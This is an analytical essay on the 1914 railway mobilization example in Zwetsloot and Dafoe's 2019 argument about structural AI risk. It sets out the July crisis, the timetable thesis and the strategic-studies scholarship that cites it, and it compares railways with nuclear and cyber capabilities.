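# The 1914 Railway Mobilization Example in Writing on Structural AI Risk

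## What happened in July 1914, and how AI risks were sorted before 2019

The railway example is the claim that rail-based mobilization helped cause or widen the First World War by demanding fast, all-or-nothing decisions. Historians and political scientists who study war have argued over it for decades, and since 2019 it has also appeared in writing on artificial intelligence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used it to argue that some AI risks are structural, meaning that they arise because a technology changes the incentives of many actors. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe both worked in political science, and their article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, was written for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. It covers the war in only a few sentences. Judging the comparison requires more detail, beginning with what it meant for an army to mobilize.

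### How armies mobilized

Mobilization means calling up reservists and moving an army to its war positions. It is partial when a government directs it at one enemy or region, and general when it covers the whole army. The continental powers depended on it because they could not afford to keep all their soldiers in uniform. A Frenchman served as a conscript in his early twenties, went home, and remained liable for call-up until he was 48. The French army had about 736,000 men in peacetime and mobilized nearly 3.8 million in August 1914.

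Reservists first travelled to a depot, where they collected uniforms and weapons and joined their regiments. The regiments then travelled to the frontier, a stage that soldiers called concentration. Both journeys were largely by rail. One French army corps (usually two infantry divisions with their guns and supplies) filled 117 trains, with forty men or eight horses to a goods wagon. The French general staff had prepared ten lines across the country, most of which would carry two corps each. It had scheduled the cavalry to travel on the third and fourth days of mobilization, the army corps from the fourth to the tenth, and the reserve divisions by the thirteenth. In Germany, the military and civilian timetables ran together for two days. On the third day, according to *Railroads During Mobilization*, civilian traffic stopped.

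Staffs could not improvise movements on this scale. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, describes the plans as rigid and the troop movements as difficult to reverse once they had begun. Some armies' plans were more rigid than others. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether he was fighting Russia as well as Serbia. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, explains that until then he could stop or reroute his trains without losing much time. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, distrusts the word "plan" because it suggests a finished document that leaders took off a shelf. Staffs kept revising their plans, and the French one in use in 1914 was Plan XVII.

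Planners prized speed because of Prussia's war with France in 1870, when Prussia moved nearly half a million men to their assembly areas in 11 days, according to HistoryNet. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, writes that there were 462,000 German soldiers on the frontier against 270,000 French, and concludes that the Germans had essentially won on the railways before the armies met. Other general staffs learned from this and built more track. The capacity of a double line rose from 12 trains a day in 1870 to 60 by 1914.

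By then some generals feared a delay of even days or hours. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their statements. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his government that once German preparations had begun, each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, warned Austria-Hungary on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Russian and French officials also believed that an enemy could mobilize in secret for a short time, which made waiting look even riskier. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seems to have thought at one point that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Van Evera thinks the fear of delay was mistaken, since the weapons of 1914 favoured the defender, but many of these men acted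 on it.

### The crisis from 28 June to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and, before acting, secured a German promise of support known as the blank cheque. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and had an alliance with France. Britain had an understanding with France and Russia but no treaty that obliged it to fight. The sequence below mostly follows MIT's course handout *The Origins of World War I* and The Open University's *The July Crisis*.

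| Date | Mobilization by the great powers | Diplomacy and war |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | | Princip kills the archduke and his wife |
| 5–6 July | | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its support |
| 23 July | | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit |
| 25 July | Russia orders preliminary measures; France begins its own; Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Serbia | Serbia accepts most of the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations |
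| 28 July | First day of Austro-Hungarian mobilization against Serbia | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary | |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization | Germany's chancellor urges restraint on Vienna; Moltke urges Vienna to mobilize |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization | Germany demands that Russia stop |
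| 1 August | Germany and France order general mobilization | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | | German troops enter Luxembourg; Germany demands passage through Belgium |
| 3 August | Britain orders its army to mobilize | Belgium refuses; Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | | German troops enter Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started all this, declared war on Russia only after Britain had come in.

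The table leaves out much of the hesitation. Tsar Nicholas II first ordered general mobilization on 29 July, then cancelled it after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and ordered a partial one instead. His generals objected that mobilizing only in the south would hinder a general mobilization later. He gave in the next day, amid false reports that Germany had already begun mobilizing. In Berlin, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had urged Austria-Hungary on for most of the crisis, but in the early hours of 30 July he asked it to accept a halt in Belgrade, the Serbian capital. That afternoon Moltke telegraphed Vienna to mobilize and promised that Germany would follow.

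Two points in the sequence matter for how scholars have since interpreted it. First, Russia began preliminary measures on 25 July, before Serbia's deadline to answer had passed, and Germany learned of them two days later. According to the MIT handout, there is still no full explanation of why Russia took them so early. Second, late on 30 July, before it knew of Russia's general mobilization, the German government committed itself to deciding by noon the next day whether to mobilize. The handout infers that war would have come even without the Russian order. That may be right, but it is a guess, because Berlin never had to make the decision without that order.

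Specialists still disagree about how much the order of events explains. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg reads the German generals' demands for action mainly as a reaction to what they were learning about Russia. Dale Copeland thinks the exact sequence of mobilizations distracts from what each government wanted.

### Why German mobilization crossed a border

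Mobilization meant different operations in Germany and Russia. German planners expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Their 1914 plan descended from the work of Alfred von Schlieffen, an earlier chief of staff, who hoped to turn a two-front war into two one-front wars, as The Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan* explains. Most of the army would attack France at once while a small force held the east. Trains would then carry the victorious troops across Germany to fight the Russians. The plan allowed six weeks to beat France, according to Sass's *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, and it depended on Russia being slow to mobilize.

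French fortresses blocked the direct route, so the army had to go through Belgium, past the fortified city of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to surprise the Belgians before a defence could be prepared. Moltke had written before the war that the attack was possible only if it came immediately, so it could not wait for the army to finish assembling. The force for Liège set out at peacetime strength, roughly half its wartime numbers. *August 3, 1914* records that its commander set 9 a.m. on 4 August as the earliest time for crossing the frontier. German troops had entered Luxembourg two days before, also as part of the deployment. According to *The First World War*, Moltke had drafted the demand for passage through Belgium as early as 26 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war on anyone.

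Russian mobilization did not include an attack like the German one on Liège. The army gathered on its own side of the frontier over several weeks, and invading enemy territory was a further step. *A Popular History of The Great War* dates the process from 29 July to 24 August and treats Russia's decision to attack before it was complete as a bold stroke. A Russian government could therefore, at least in principle, order general mobilization and keep negotiating. The tsar and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently did not realize until late in the crisis that for Germany mobilization meant war.

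Russia could mobilize without attacking anyone, but its mobilization made it urgent for Germany to attack. If the Russian army assembled undisturbed, Germany would have to divide its forces between east and west and could not defeat France quickly. According to Jervis and colleagues, this put Germany under pressure to move before Russian preparations went too far.

### The timetable thesis

The best-known statement of the railway example is by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. His short book *War by Timetable* (1969) acknowledged Europe's long-standing rivalries over industry, colonies and territory, but located the specific flaw in the great powers' war plans, above all Germany's. Every plan depended on railways, and once a crisis set the plans going, he argued, war became unavoidable. Elsewhere he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". This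 thesis is disputed, which matters for any argument that borrows it. Derrick quotes Taylor's line but notes another view, that the alliances were the cause and the railways only a catalyst. Gavin goes further, arguing that political rivalries caused the war and railways did not, though he grants that faith in a short, offensive war made governments readier to gamble. Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the continental governments had given so little thought to what a settlement might contain.

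### Accident risk and misuse risk

By 2018, people who wrote about the dangers of AI commonly sorted them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a prevailing approach in the field. They criticize it but also credit it with prompting useful work on both kinds of harm.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. Their example is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. The natural remedy is better engineering, so people who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning researchers. They wanted systems whose behaviour humans can understand (interpretability) and that do not fail catastrophically in new situations (robustness).

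Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. For example, someone might use a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic recording or video, to deceive the public during a political dispute. Better engineering does little to prevent this, because the system may already work perfectly. The discussion therefore turned to keeping powerful tools from people who would misuse them. Proposals included reviewing AI research before publication and learning from biotechnology, a field with long experience of knowledge that can both help and harm.

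July 1914 is hard to classify under this scheme. The trains mostly ran as their planners intended, so nothing like the car crash happened. Whether anyone misused the railways depends on what the men who gave the orders were trying to do, and scholars disagree about that. Some hold that incentives pushed cautious leaders into a war they did not want. Others blame military organizations, whose standing plans left governments few options, and still others think leaders chose war knowingly. This disagreement leaves open what kind of failure 1914 was and whether it illustrates what AI writers use it for.

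## The railway passage in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article

Lawfare published the article on 11 February 2019. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe had earlier studied reputation and honour as motives for war, and the role of technology in history, which may be why the article uses a war as an example.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to sorting risks into accidents and misuse because it directs attention to the last step before a harm. An analyst looks at the person who misused the system, or at the system that failed, and proposes ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools or punishment for the culprits. They think the causal chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. They write that technologies "often create risk by shaping the environment and incentives" that people face. Their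 first example is the railways, which they discuss in three sentences.

### The premises and the hedges

Written out as an argument, those three sentences contain five premises and a conclusion.

| Step | How firmly Zwetsloot and Dafoe put it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Railways required speedy, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization | Part of "a prominent interpretation" | The link between the technology and the leaders' choices |
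| They did so because schedules interlocked | Part of the same interpretation | The reason leaders could not take a smaller step |
| This contributed to the war's outbreak and scope | "A contributing factor", whose importance scholars still debate | The claim that the technology did great harm |
| The war came from defensive decisions and uncertainty | "Many argue", and only "largely" | The claim that this was not misuse |
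| The railways worked as intended and nobody deliberately misused them | Implied, but never stated outright about 1914 | The claim that this was neither accident nor misuse |
| Conclusion: a technology can do great harm without accident or misuse | Such technologies "could have potentially far-reaching negative effects" | The case for a structural perspective |

Speed and indivisibility are separate properties, and the danger comes from having both. If mobilization had been fast but divisible, a government could have answered a small threat with a small step. If it had been indivisible but slow for everyone, diplomats would have had weeks to talk before anyone lost much by waiting. With both, a leader who fears falling behind has to choose early between doing nothing and calling up the whole army. This description fits Germany best, since its plan began with an attack in the west even though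 the crisis was in the east. It fits the others less well, since the tsar did order a partial mobilization and Conrad could still reroute his trains for the first few days.

The phrase "interlocking schedules" could mean two things. Within a country, thousands of train movements depend on each other, so a military staff cannot change some without disrupting the rest. Between countries, one army's mobilization forces its neighbours to mobilize too, which is how Gavin used "interlocking" in 2017. The first meaning better fits the wording of the 2019 passage, where the schedules are the reason decisions were all-or-nothing. A structural argument also needs the second, because a government's overly rigid timetable is an organizational problem that becomes a problem for many actors only if its neighbours have to react. Gavin's account of the mechanism is close to the article's, but that does not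 show that Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew on it. They name no historian in the passage and do not identify the "many".

"Outbreak and scope" also combines two claims, and the one about scope is easier to defend. Germany's rail-based plan turned a quarrel over Serbia into an invasion of Belgium and France. Someone could accept this and still think the governments would have gone to war without any pressure from timetables. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim very little about either outbreak or scope, since "a contributing factor" need not be necessary or even large.

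The premise about defensive decisions is more open to dispute. In an essay published by Verso Books, the historian Paul Schroeder writes that most scholars see Germany's drive for world power as the main force behind events. He adds that the debate is now more about the aims behind the July crisis than about who began it, since most scholars trace it to Germany and Austria-Hungary. So "many argue" is accurate, but a reader might take it to mean "most", and by Schroeder's account most scholars lean the other way.

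Zwetsloot and Dafoe hedge the last premise, on intended function and misuse, the least. They write that technologies such as railways can cause harm "even when they are not deliberately misused". This is a condition and not quite a statement about 1914, so the example illustrates it only if the railways were not deliberately misused that year. "Working as intended" is also an odd phrase for a military timetable. Staffs intended the trains to deliver armies to a war, and the trains did so. If the timetable interpretation is right, the timetables also made the war more likely, which the staffs did not intend.

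### What a disputed example can support

Zwetsloot and Dafoe deal with the scholarly dispute in half a sentence and say the example illustrates the broader point anyway. Whether that is good enough depends on which point they mean, because the article makes several, some stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that a technology could do great harm without malfunction or misuse. A coherent mechanism is enough to support this. If leaders who wanted peace could still mobilize because waiting was dangerous, then such harm is possible, whatever happened in July 1914. Textbooks often use invented cases in this way, and a disputed real case works at least as well.

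A stronger claim is that such harm has already happened, on the scale of a world war. A disputed case cannot establish this, and how far it falls short depends on which part of the history is wrong. If railways had little effect on the decisions, the example shows no harm from the technology, and the argument needs a different case. If leaders knowingly chose war, the harm is real, but much of it begins to look like misuse, since an avoidable war of conquest is surely an unethical use of railways.

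Even then, the railways might have changed the incentives of people who were willing to fight. Gavin describes the argument that Germany's lead in mobilization was a "wasting asset". France and Russia planned to improve their railways, so German leaders who thought war was inevitable had a reason to prefer it in 1914 rather than a few years later. This is a motive for preventive war (war now, because the balance will worsen), not preemptive war (war because an attack seems imminent). It would be a structural effect on leaders who were far from purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not use this version, which would have made their example depend less on the premise about defensive decisions.

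The most ambitious part of the article's claim that technologies often create risk by changing incentives is the word "often". One case could not support a claim about frequency, even if every historian agreed on the case. That would take a survey of technologies, including those that changed incentives and did no harm, and the article contains no such survey. It recommends bringing historians and social scientists into AI policy because many of them study how bad outcomes such as wars come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. The railway passage works reasonably well as an example of what these scholars could offer, including their dispute over the case.

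Dafoe also made the general argument without mentioning railways, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from the same year (Dafoe 2019). The slides place "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse, and credit the idea to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They list eight such sources, including high uncertainty, unclear responsibility, irreversible achievements and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as properties that make AI hard to govern, so the list mixes features of the technology with features of the world around it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's summary on the Center for the Governance of AI website also leaves out the railways.

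The article's argument does not depend on the timetable thesis, but the 1914 example does more to persuade readers than the phrase "for illustration" suggests. The article's AI cases are mostly forecasts, and the First World War is its only example in which millions of people died. Readers who conclude that structural risks can be catastrophic probably do so because of 1914, an example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call disputed.

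### The avalanche and the one-agent counterfactual

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish their structural approach from the older ones by what each would have us change. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that the harm would have been much less likely if one agent had behaved differently. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, such a change would leave the risk about the same. The one-agent counterfactual is the question of whether changing one actor's behaviour would have helped much, and a "no" is a sign that the risk is structural.

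Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche. One can ask what set it off, perhaps a skier or a loud noise, but it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep. Whittlestone and a colleague explain the reasoning in their post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Many people might set off the avalanche, and preventing it by controlling them would mean stopping every one. Changing the slope, or the steepness of the trails people use, deals with them all at once.

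If Princip had missed, there would have been no war over that assassination, so in one sense a single agent made all the difference. A structural analyst can accept this and still argue that the chance of a great war in the next few years would have been nearly as high, because some other incident would have set off the same reactions. This claim is harder to test because it concerns the level of risk rather than one event. We can see that a war happened, but not how likely it was the year before. Gavin points out that Europe went through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans between 1905 and 1913 without a war among the great powers. Either the underlying risk had risen by 1914, or the trigger mattered more than the structural account suggests.

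Changing one agent might not help, for two reasons. One is replacement, as with the skiers, where if one person does not do it, another will. The other is pushback. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Dafoe said that history is not just the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system may respond to a push in one direction with an equal force in the other. It may also respond more weakly, or amplify the push. If one government in an arms race holds back, for example, its rivals may hold back too, or they may hurry to exploit the gap. The one-agent counterfactual applies only when the push has little net effect, and an analyst has to show that this is true in a given case.

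In the same interview Dafoe also said that in crises and other pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. He gave this as a reason for advising the leaders of an AI company. This view is awkward for the railway example, because July 1914 is one of the clearest historical cases of a crisis in the hands of a few people. It does not contradict the 2019 article, which applies its assumption to "many situations", not all. The two views are compatible if structure determines how often dangerous crises arise and individuals determine how some of them end. In that case the avalanche is a good comparison for Europe in the decade before the war, but less so for the last week of July.

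The avalanche comparison also leaves out expectations, the part of the mechanism that matters most in the railway story. If the timetable interpretation is right, the pressure on governments in 1914 came from what each thought the others were about to do, and a believable assurance could in principle have lowered it overnight. Nothing comparable can flatten a mountain, so a reader who takes the avalanche too literally will think of structure as fixed, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe want people to change it through shared norms and institutions.

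### A perspective or a class of risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define a structural perspective but give no one-sentence definition of structural risk. The perspective considers how technology shapes the broader environment in harmful ways, as well as how it fails or is misused. They then list questions for an analyst to ask. Does the technology make defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart? Does it produce capabilities that spread easily and have both good and bad uses? Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding? Does it create new trade-offs, between private gain and public harm or between safety and performance? Does it make competition look more like winner-take-all? Railways before 1914 raise at least the questions about telling defense from offense and about uncertainty or misunderstanding, since an army that assembled to defend itself looked much like one that assembled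 to attack.

Near the end of the article, however, Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of "structural risks" as if these were a separate class. Whittlestone argues that structure is primarily a perspective. Any risk can have structural causes, including one that is also an accident or misuse. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how important the structural causes of a given risk are.

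Whether structure is a perspective or a separate class of risk matters a good deal for the railway example. If it is a perspective, an analyst can apply it to 1914 whatever the leaders wanted, because even an aggressive government would have acted under incentives that railways helped to create. If it is a separate class, the example belongs there only if 1914 was not mainly misuse, and the argument then depends on the disputed premise about defensive decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe lean towards the perspective. They note in a parenthesis that crisis escalation can also be malicious, which they could not say if the classes excluded each other. But they introduce the railways as a technology that nobody deliberately misused, which could suggest a separate class.

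Some readers have also taken "structural" to mean that nobody is to blame. In a comment on Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests to him that the problem was in the structure and that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. The one-agent counterfactual does not imply this, because a minister might be guilty of recklessness even if a replacement would have been just as reckless.

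### Two directions of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the structural perspective into two questions. The first is how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and whether it pushes even competent, well-meaning leaders towards costly or risky choices. The second is how the existing environment changes what people do with AI. The railway passage illustrates only the first question, because it describes how trains put pressure on governments.

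Their main AI example of the first kind concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide this as long as the enemy cannot find them. AI and other new technologies might improve data collection and processing enough for a state to track and destroy these weapons and their command systems. A government that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to protect itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

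The parallel with the railways is close. In both cases the technology makes waiting dangerous, so frightened governments move early, and each early move frightens the others. This is crisis instability, and it does not require a technical malfunction or a malicious actor.

The railway and nuclear examples also differ. A government that mobilized late in 1914 expected to lose ground, as Joffre had warned, but it would still have had an army. A nuclear power that waited too long might lose its ability to retaliate at all, which is a much stronger reason to act. Anyone could see a railway line on a map, but a state might not know whether its submarines were still hidden, and it could panic over a capability its enemy did not have. The trains also carried soldiers into battle, so their part in the war was partly direct. If the nuclear scenario is plausible, it better illustrates an indirect effect,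 though it has no historical outcome to cite.

The article gives other examples of this first direction. AI might help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, which would encourage states to break into each other's networks before a crisis. Outside security, it might favour large companies, make replacing workers with machines more attractive, or make personal data easier to collect and sell. The railway example represents the security cases much better than these economic ones, which lack the urgency of mobilization. Labour markets change over years, and a company does not lose everything by waiting a few days.

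Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the second direction with the early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's early 2019 account, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. They feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that better engineering might have helped, but argue that career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

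In the crash, the incentives came before the dangerous system, whereas in the railway example the system came first. The risk categories also overlap more. Whittlestone calls the crash an accident risk with structural causes. One commenter on the post objects that engineers who switched off a brake must have known the car would be less safe, and another comment lists the legal distinctions between intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. Recklessness seems the closest fit, since the engineers apparently accepted a known chance of harm.

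The crash doesn't give a clear "no" to the one-agent question either. If the engineers had left the brake enabled, the car might have stopped, and they might well have left it enabled if the chief executive had asked for safety before progress. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would presumably answer that other engineers under the same pressures would have made a similar trade sooner or later, which is plausible but can't be established from one crash.

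Their other example of the second direction is closer to 1914. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and were "operating at machine speed". Policymakers like Work know that such systems can fail, but they may feel that they need the speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this pressure is harder to fix than the pressures at Uber, because a national government can regulate carmakers but no comparable authority can regulate states.

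The history of railways could also have illustrated this direction of influence. Prussia's victories led other powers to build more track, so competition between states shaped the railways before the railways affected states' decisions in a crisis. Dafoe's 2025 interview includes a similar historical case. Japan's rulers largely gave up firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and showed that the country could no longer safely do without them. Dafoe said that a new technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". The 2019 passage starts later, after states had laid the tracks and written the timetables.

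## How the example reached AI writing from the study of war

Zwetsloot and Dafoe needed only three sentences for the railway example because students of war had been using it for half a century. American policymakers facing a foreign crisis tend to think first of Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. Scholars of international relations, Gavin writes, are more likely to cite July 1914. Several of the scholars' central concepts draw on that crisis, including preemptive war, preventive war and inadvertent war. An inadvertent war is one that no leader wanted at the start of the crisis and that results from the interaction of the leaders' moves.

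Many of these scholars were mainly worried about nuclear weapons. No crisis had led to a war between nuclear powers, so they studied an older crisis in which new technology and frightened governments seemed to have produced a catastrophe.

### Schelling on preparations that look like an attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, discusses 1914 in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long excerpts from the discussion. Schelling begins with railways and army reserves, which together let a country put a huge army on its frontier within days. The movement was so complicated that nobody could easily stop it, and he compares halting it to a stoppage at Grand Central station in rush hour. A country preparing to defend itself took the same steps as one preparing to attack, so its neighbours had to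 guess which it was doing. They could not safely wait to find out, because whoever reached the frontier first would have an advantage. Their own preparations then gave the first country a reason to hurry.

Russia's choice in late July shows how this could trap even a cautious government. General mobilization would protect Russia against a German attack, but it would threaten Germany, which might mobilize in response. Partial mobilization would not threaten Germany, but Schelling thought Russia could not convert it into general mobilization, so it would leave Russia exposed. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, summarizes Taylor's thesis as one of helpless governments and runaway trains, but in Schelling's account leaders still have choices, though all of them are dangerous.

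The trap depended on geography as well as railways. Schelling imagines the great powers as islands, with a hundred miles of rough water between each country and its worst enemy. An invader's troopships would have been easy targets, and the defender could have moved men and supplies quickly to the beaches. Even an aggressor would then have preferred to goad its opponent into attacking first. Railways would presumably have helped to keep the peace in that Europe by carrying defenders to the coast.

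Schelling looked to 1914 for a lesson about bombers. On warning of an attack, they had to take off or risk destruction on the ground, and once in the air they had to head for their targets because circling wasted fuel. If the alarm was false, they returned with tired crews and less fuel, less ready than before. Missiles that crews had to fuel shortly before launch could create the same problem, as could civilians in shelters, who could not stay there indefinitely. In each case, the government takes a precaution it cannot keep up for long, then feels pressure to act before the precaution runs out. This pressure differs somewhat from the fear of being late, and 1914 illustrates it less well, because an army could wait at the frontier far longer than a bomber could circle.

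Schelling's remedy was to buy weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in submarines, because a government that could still retaliate after an attack would be able to wait. On this view, peace depends on how much each side gains by attacking first. If one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, having more aircraft than the enemy is only a modest advantage. Schelling also conceded, in a passage that Isegoria includes, that some instability might make governments more careful, as passengers may behave better in a canoe than in a rowboat. If so, fear of a war starting as it did in 1914 could help prevent one.

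### Jervis and Van Evera on the faith in attack

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article that Van Evera calls pathbreaking. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis emphasized two conditions that make the dilemma better or worse: whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and states cannot tell the difference, and even a government that is content with its borders may then have to behave like an aggressor.

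Jervis traced the dangers of 1914 to Bismarck's wars, which Prussia had won quickly and with fairly light losses. Statesmen assumed the next war would go the same way, so they recruited allies in peacetime and armed quickly when their rivals did. Once war seemed likely, each side believed that by moving first it could advance far enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilization, and each knew the other believed this too.

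The navies, by contrast, each prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war, because submarines, mines and coastal defences made it too dangerous to attack an enemy fleet in port. This is useful evidence because the same governments, in the same crisis, expected less advantage from attacking at sea than on land. The evidence is limited, though, because Germany had a smaller fleet than Britain and would have had good reason to be careful anyway.

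For Jervis, railways mattered mostly because they changed how easily one country could invade another, which is a broader claim than the one about interlocking schedules. A country with few roads and no railways made a good buffer, which is why the British politician Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan. Russia built its lines to a broader gauge than its neighbours did, which complicated supply both for invaders and for Russian armies advancing abroad.

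Jervis also described a case in which people learned too much from 1914. Many in Britain came to think of the First World War as a mistake that skilful conciliation could have avoided. Partly for this reason, they tended to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Conciliation might have calmed an insecure government, but it did not work on Hitler's aggressive one.

Van Evera built on Jervis's theory in 1984 and applied it to the July crisis in much more detail. He argues that the chain of causes began in the decades before the war, when European armies and publics convinced themselves that attackers had the advantage, although rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened defenders. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to show mathematically that better guns favoured attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute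 than the defenders when everyone fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when everyone fires ten times. He did not account for the fact that defenders usually fire from behind cover.

According to Van Evera, such a belief has five main consequences, all of which he finds in 1914. States become more expansionist, because conquest looks easy and necessary for safety. They have more to gain from mobilizing or striking first. They worry more about future shifts in power, which makes preventive war attractive. They take greater diplomatic risks, such as presenting rivals with faits accomplis. They also keep more secrets, which leads other states to miscalculate more.

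He complains that American strategists, including Schelling and Jervis, had assumed that the war was preemptive without making clear whether or how it was. A state has a reason to mobilize first only if it can hide its preparations for a while, the head start would change the balance of forces, and that change would affect who holds territory. The historical record suggests that many leaders thought all three conditions held. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, for example, apparently did not realize that his government would announce general mobilization on red posters in the streets. The German ambassador reportedly caused consternation when he brought one to Sazonov's ministry.

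Governments detected most of each other's major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Van Evera therefore estimates that the longest head start anyone could gain was about two to four days. Leaders thought a lead of one to three days would matter, so they still felt an incentive to move first. He concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", which is a weaker finding than people usually attach to the railway example.

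His account also fits awkwardly with the 2019 article's premise about defensive decisions. Van Evera thinks the war resulted largely from a clash between an expansionist Germany and the countries that resisted it. But he adds that fear drove much of the expansion, and he quotes Jervis's view that Germany seemed to have no way to simply keep what it had. If that is right, German motives are harder to sort into aggressive and defensive ones.

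Other specialists soon joined the argument. A collection of articles on offence and defence, whose contents are listed by Harvard's Belfer Center, devotes a whole part to the First World War. Besides Van Evera's article, it contains Jack Snyder's on civil-military relations in "1914 and 1984", Scott Sagan's *1914 Revisited*, an exchange between Snyder and Sagan, and Jonathan Shimshoni's article on technology and military advantage. Students of the field would have met 1914 there as a standard but disputed case.

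### Gavin's comparison with cyber conflict

By 2017 the example had moved from writing on nuclear weapons to writing on cyber conflict. The historian Gavin's chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a collection that tests fourteen historical analogies, is subtitled "The 1914 Railroad Analogy". He asks whether we can learn anything from the effect of railways on the July crisis about cyber capabilities in a future crisis between great powers, and he finds four similarities.

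Both technologies are facilitating, meaning they work best in support of other forces. Trains delivered the soldiers and weapons that decided battles in 1914, and a cyberattack cannot occupy a country by itself. Both also began as civilian technologies that transformed the economy. This makes restrictions costly and military uses hard to identify in advance, although some cyber tools have no civilian purpose. Gavin's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

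Third, both technologies are globalizing because they bring societies into closer contact. Such contact did not prevent war in 1914, although optimists expect it to discourage war by giving countries a stake in each other's prosperity. Finally, both compress time and space, which gives leaders less time to decide and may overwhelm institutions that developed when the pace was slower.

Of the four similarities, only the compression of time is close to the mechanism that made railways seem dangerous. Steamships also supported armies, came from civilian trade and connected distant societies, yet few people blame them for the July crisis. The four similarities therefore support the analogy less strongly than their number suggests.

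The differences that Gavin describes concern what rivals can see, whom they can blame, how easily plans can change and who has the capability.

| | Railways | Cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Lines and rolling stock stood in the open, so rivals could count and compare them | They depend mostly on software and skilled people, and rivals can hardly measure them before use |
| Attribution | Anyone could tell where a military train came from and where it was going | Victims may never identify the attacker |
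| Rigidity | Governments could not quickly change the direction or size of the network, and a switch to military use was obvious and hard to reverse | Operators can adapt them, limit their effects, and switch between civilian and military uses unnoticed |
| State control | Railways reflected the power of the state to mobilize resources | Non-state groups can use them too |

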